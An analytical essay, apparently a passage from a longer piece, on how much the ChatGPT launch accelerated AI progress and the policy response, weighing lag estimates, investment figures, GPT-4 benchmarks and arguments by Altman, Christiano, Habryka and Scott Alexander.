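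Eight months is an upper estimate of the lag, because GLM-5.3 was already available in September. But the lag could be longer for other abilities, since Anthropic compared only one skill, and even there it wrote only that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos. Mythos had also been on sale since June, and developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, so the lag might have been longer if Anthropic had kept Mythos private. Schneier also mentions an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well as Mythos when its users gave it more help, so an attacker with enough skill may not have to wait for an open model as good as the best private one. These cases suggest that a company can keep a capability out of the open for about four to eight months, even if every other large company cooperates.

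A lag of the same length matters more when the technology is improving quickly. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was down to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A developer eight months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader's if the doubling time is eight months, but only about a third as long if it is 4.7. Faster progress also lets competitors reach the leader's present level sooner. A competitor who can handle tasks half as long as the leader's today will get there in 4.7 months instead of eight.

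### What lengthens a delay

The delay depends most on the number of capable rivals, which depends partly on the cost of copying the withheld system. Two students could copy GPT-2 for $50,000. In 2024, Amodei told Perrigo that training Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million, and that he expected the best models of that year to cost about $1 billion. Few organisations can spend that much, but those that can are also the closest to a launch, so high costs mainly exclude rivals that would have launched last. In 2022, several companies had already paid for a large language model, and turning it into a chatbot was cheap by comparison.

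Secrecy lengthens a delay only while it lasts. Even a 10 per cent chance of a leak each month adds up to a 47 per cent chance within six months. People at large companies talk to each other, and a partial leak may be worse than an open announcement, as OpenAI's reaction to the rumour about Claude suggests. Restricting access is also difficult. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

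Secrecy also makes it hard for companies to cooperate. The groups that copied GPT-2 could follow OpenAI's policy in 2019 only because OpenAI had explained it. Hiding a model is better if competitors would treat the news as a threat, but if they already want to wait and need to know that others will too, it is better to announce the model and keep it private.

An agreement that binds everyone would work much better than either. In the simple model, a law that made every company wait three months before launching a chatbot that was ready would delay the first launch by exactly three months, however many competitors there were. If Anthropic alone waited three months, the delay would be only about 20 days. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei asked Congress for a law of this kind in a November 2026 essay, which would make every laboratory at or near the frontier wait 60 to 90 days. On the same day,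 OpenAI asked all such laboratories to commit to never building superintelligence if that meant losing control of it, but it gave no threshold or timetable.

Companies also need a way to check that their rivals are waiting. In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The blog Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the training begin. It accepted that the schedule had changed, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a competitor deciding whether to wait as well would need stronger evidence, such as findings from inspectors with access to the company's computing records.

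A law would also have to cover the companies most likely to launch. If a three-month wait bound Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but exempted all other companies, whose combined rate is 1/12, the expected delay would fall from three months to 2.3. It would fall much further if the exempt companies were as close to a launch as Stability was in the summer of 2022.

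## What a later breakthrough would have changed

OpenAI's order to launch ChatGPT probably brought the public breakthrough forward by three to six months. An early breakthrough attracts money and competitors to AI, which hastens the arrival of more dangerous systems. But it also gives researchers, the public and governments an earlier start on preparing for those systems, so it isn't obvious whether a later breakthrough would have been better.

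### From dollars to weeks

Christiano and Habryka measured the effect on the pace of AI by how much sooner the world would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Habryka attributed $10 billion of extra investment to ChatGPT, or 2 to 5 per cent of the $200 billion to $500 billion he estimated for all AI investment in 2023. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks if it lasted, and by less than a week if it lasted only a year.

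He did not show how he converted percentages to weeks, but simple arithmetic gives similar answers. If the world spends $500 billion a year on AI, $10 billion is one week's spending. If it spends $200 billion, $10 billion is 2.6 weeks' spending. If annual spending has grown several times over by the time AGI is close, the same sum saves only a few days. A lasting increase saves more. If investment doubles every year, raising it permanently by 2 per cent puts it a week and a half ahead of schedule, and raising it by 5 per cent puts it almost four weeks ahead. These increases would bring AGI forward by less than that, because progress also depends on skilled people and on experiments that take time.

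Christiano estimated that, overall, AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. He wondered whether the number of people entering the field mattered more than the money.

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT hastened AGI by 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, whereas most AI investment pays for applications that do little to hasten it. He therefore multiplied the effect of each dollar by three to five, which turns Christiano's one to two weeks into 3 to 10. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. For example, a 10 per cent chance of hastening AGI by a year adds about five weeks to the average, which raises the range to 8 to 15 weeks.

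Every input to these estimates was a guess, and Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about his multiplier. The estimates also don't include how soon another chatbot would have taken ChatGPT's place. If the breakthrough had come three months later and everything after it had moved back by the same amount, AGI would have come at most 13 weeks later. An estimate of 16 weeks therefore requires either a longer wait or some lasting harm from the way the breakthrough happened. Habryka did fear lasting harm, because he considered Microsoft and Google much less careful than the existing leaders of AGI laboratories.

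### What investors spent in 2023

Habryka's guess of about $100 billion for investment in new companies was very close to the $95.99 billion that HPCwire's *Exciting Updates From Stanford HAI’s Seventh Annual AI Index Report* (2024) gives for private investment in AI that year. Gizmodo gives $189.2 billion for all corporate investment, which also includes mergers and acquisitions. Neither figure includes what Google and Microsoft spent on their own researchers and data centres. Habryka expected most of the extra $10 billion to come from such spending and from investment across the industry, so we can check only part of his estimate against these figures.

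ChatGPT did not start a general boom in AI investment in 2023. Total corporate investment in AI fell by about 20 per cent and private investment by 7 per cent. Investment might have fallen further without ChatGPT, since investors had already been cutting back the year before. They shifted money towards products like ChatGPT. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that funding for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like, grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion. Its share of private AI investment therefore rose from about 3 per cent to 26 per cent.

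Funding for generative AI grew by about $22 billion, more than twice Habryka's figure for ChatGPT's whole effect. But New Electronics' *Funding for generative AI surges* lists Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI among the largest investments, and OpenAI was already trying to raise money when it launched ChatGPT. Without that deal, the growth is about $12 billion, and other causes, such as the popularity of image generators, must explain some of that. Habryka's $10 billion is therefore plausible if Google's own spending makes up a good part of it.

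The shift in funding also supports his use of a multiplier. Although $10 billion is a small share of all AI investment, it was 40 per cent of what investors put into generative AI in 2023. But if the breakthrough had come in the spring of 2023, some of the first year's funding would probably have arrived a few months late, in the second year, rather than never. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) puts corporate investment at $252.3 billion in 2024, including $33.9 billion of private money for generative AI.

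### Meeting GPT-4 first

If OpenAI had kept to its March 2023 plan, most people's first fluent chatbot would have run on GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the two models on dozens of tests, many of them exams written for people.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for American lawyers (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| Medical self-assessment (%) | 53 | 75 |
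| Advanced Placement calculus (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| US biology olympiad, semi-final (out of 150) | 43 | 87 |
| Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (%) | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| Short programming tasks in Python (%) | 48.1 | 67.0 |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| Advanced Placement English literature (out of 5) | 2 | 2 |

The most famous of these results was on the bar exam, where OpenAI placed GPT-3.5 in the bottom tenth of test-takers and GPT-4 around the top tenth. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argued that GPT-4's ranking was too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises his results as placing GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July and somewhat below the middle of qualified lawyers. GPT-4 did worst on the written parts. But its 85-point gain over GPT-3.5 does not depend on the comparison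 group, and it moved the score from a clear fail to a clear pass.

The difference was smaller in ordinary use. OpenAI had both models answer 5,214 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT or its service for developers. Contractors who did not know which model had written each answer preferred GPT-4's 70.2 per cent of the time. OpenAI had removed very short requests such as greetings, on which the models would presumably have differed less.

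By comparison, contractors had preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. In log odds, the scale that OpenAI's reward models use, that is an improvement of 1.73, while the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is 0.86. If the two can be added, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have been at most one and a half times as big as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. This estimate is very rough because the two comparisons used different requests and contractors. Most people had never used GPT-3 either, so they would have been comparing GPT-4 with a customer-service bot, and the extra improvement would have been an even smaller part of their surprise.

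The surprise would have been different, however. In November 2022 people mostly shared ChatGPT's poems, jokes and bits of code. If the first popular chatbot had been able to pass the bar exam, it would have drawn more attention to professional jobs from the start. It would also have made fewer mistakes, since GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own tests of factual accuracy.

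ChatGPT's early release gave the public little time to get used to the weaker model. The new Bing, which ran on GPT-4, opened to testers 69 days later, and GPT-4 itself came out after 104 days. The release also didn't close the gap between what OpenAI had built and what the public had seen. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from its original training, so the company had already had most of this ability for months when GPT-3.5 was amazing the public.

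### Altman's case for gradual release

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Altman defended early releases by arguing that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, because it lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI, adapt the economy and pass regulations while the stakes are fairly low. He concluded that OpenAI should release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from how people use each one. He acknowledged that releases have downsides, including "accelerating an unsafe race", and wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the downsides came to outweigh the benefits.

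This is a general policy and does not explain why OpenAI hurried in November, but a release can have good effects its makers did not intend.

Christiano had made a similar argument about RLHF a month earlier. He argued that if researchers avoid making AI more useful, people underestimate it for longer, so progress is slower now but faster and more abrupt later, when they realise their mistake. He wanted the first training runs capable of transforming society to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because companies that already spend heavily have less room to increase their spending suddenly. He thought such effects cancel most of the benefit of a delay. He later added a footnote saying that hastening a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" by a week was not a major harm and might even be good.

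Altman also argued that developing AGI sooner could make the later stages slower and safer, because shorter timelines leave "less of a compute overhang" (quoted in Lovely, *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*). A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly use once they find better methods, which is different from the overhang that ChatGPT exposed. If AGI comes early, it will have fewer chips to use. Lovely considers this argument inconsistent with Altman's later plans to expand chip production, which would increase the stock.

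Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected that OpenAI was not really following a gradual policy. He wrote in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that a company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT, helped Microsoft launch Bing and prepared GPT-4 within a few months.

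Alexander's more general objection was that even harmless popular chatbots speed up AI research, which leaves less time to learn how to control dangerous systems. He cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose estimate for the arrival of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031 in a year. He thought this was probably an overreaction, and many other things had happened that year, so the change is weak evidence of ChatGPT's own effect.

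Alexander also suggested three reasons someone might accept this loss of time. A careful company could build a lead now and slow down later, when safety research would be more useful. Early research could use up the easy improvements, so that later progress would depend on slow and conspicuous purchases of computing power. An early scare could also unite governments while there was still time to act. He doubted all three. Competitors had caught up with OpenAI within months, so it had no lasting lead that would let it slow down later. Safety researchers told him they already had plenty of work to do on existing models. And each plan relied on companies and governments behaving well later.

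The disagreement depends partly on what limits progress. One critic of OpenAI described two extreme cases. If the price of computing power alone determines when AGI arrives, releasing weaker systems early doesn't bring AGI closer, and it gives everyone more time to study them. If AGI depends on new ideas, each early success brings the next idea sooner and leaves less time before AGI. The critic thought reality was closer to the second case and that OpenAI had brought systems like ChatGPT forward by three to seven years. But that estimate covers OpenAI's whole decision to scale up language models and develop RLHF. The models already existed by November 2022, so delaying the launch could not have recovered those years.

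### Time before and after the breakthrough

Suppose the breakthrough comes d weeks earlier and brings AGI forward by w weeks. The world then has d fewer weeks to prepare before the breakthrough and d − w more weeks after it. If a week of preparation before the breakthrough is worth a fraction v of a week after it, the earlier breakthrough helps when v is less than 1 − w/d.

If ChatGPT brought the breakthrough forward by four months, d is about 17. With Christiano's one to four weeks for w, the early release helped if a week of preparation before the breakthrough was worth less than 76 to 94 per cent as much as a week after it. With Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, the threshold falls to between 6 and 53 per cent, so the release helped only if little useful preparation was happening beforehand.

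A week of technical safety research before ChatGPT's release was probably worth almost as much as a week after it. Safety researchers had been able to study GPT-3 since 2020 and InstructGPT since early 2022, so they already had realistic systems to work with when ChatGPT brought them more colleagues and funding. Some people argue that safety research before language models was largely wasted, because researchers imagined AI that worked more like an ordinary computer program, but that argument doesn't apply to the weeks just before ChatGPT.

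Most governments had done little about general-purpose AI before the breakthrough, so the case for an early breakthrough rests mainly on politics.

### Whether governments would have reacted anyway

Some critics of OpenAI deny that ChatGPT deserves credit for the political response. They argue that some system would eventually have frightened the public, and that if a slower race had also slowed AI progress, this would have happened at the same level of capability, with as much time left to act. They do see the race between companies as a real effect of the release, because it used up time that could not be recovered.

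This argument works only if a later breakthrough would have delayed the technology by about as much as it delayed the alarm. In the calculation above, w would then be as large as d, and an early release would gain no time after the breakthrough. GPT-4 is a counterexample, at least in the short run. OpenAI finished training it before anyone outside had seen ChatGPT, so keeping ChatGPT private would have delayed the alarm without delaying GPT-4. Models would then have been more capable by the time the public became worried. The argument is stronger for models that companies began only after ChatGPT, using money and staff that its success brought them.

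The events of 2023 give some idea of what the alarm depended on. On 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Altman testified before the US Senate in May. Later that month he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models.

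The timing and wording of the open letter suggest that GPT-4 prompted it, which supports the view that people become alarmed as models become more capable. GPT-4 would probably have come out at about the same time even if OpenAI had never rushed out ChatGPT. But the letter's signatories also complained of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, which ChatGPT had done much to start. The public's alarm was partly a reaction to this competition, so the alarm cannot have been certain if the competition was avoidable.

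Politicians also had to take the warnings seriously. By March 2023, many of them and tens of millions of voters had used ChatGPT. The muted reaction to LaMDA in the summer of 2022 suggests that a letter about a system nobody could try would have had much less effect. OpenAI's original plan would hardly have changed the date of the Bletchley summit if politicians were reacting mainly to GPT-4, but would have moved it to between February and May 2024 if they were reacting to mass use. GPT-4 and its updated versions were still among the best models then, so governments would have been dealing with much the same technology.

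A delay of some months would probably have mattered most where governments already had a timetable. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, when few people had heard of language models. The European Parliament added duties for the developers of such models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the law that December, six months before European elections. If the breakthrough had come in the autumn of 2023, Parliament might have settled its position without those duties. ChatGPT was not the only reason for them, though, since the member states had been discussing rules for general-purpose AI during 2022.

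Stanford HAI reports that mentions of AI in legislatures reached a record in 2023, and that US regulators passed more AI-related regulations than ever before. But this attention did not always lead to lasting rules. No leading laboratory paused its training in response to the letter, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. An extra three to six months of political attention is worth less if governments do not act on it.

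Habryka feared that the race would make regulation harder, because Microsoft and Google would both invest heavily in AI. Another commenter replied that large companies might welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors. Altman's testimony fits this somewhat, since he asked the Senate to license the most powerful models. But companies can ask for regulation in general and still oppose specific laws, so his testimony does not show that the race made strict rules more likely.

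Without OpenAI, the political response might have been smaller as well as later. ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 came out within four months, and this pace alarmed people who might have ignored any one of them alone. If the public had met AI gradually through Google's search engine, people would have had the time to adjust that Altman wanted for them, but governments might never have been worried enough to hold a summit.
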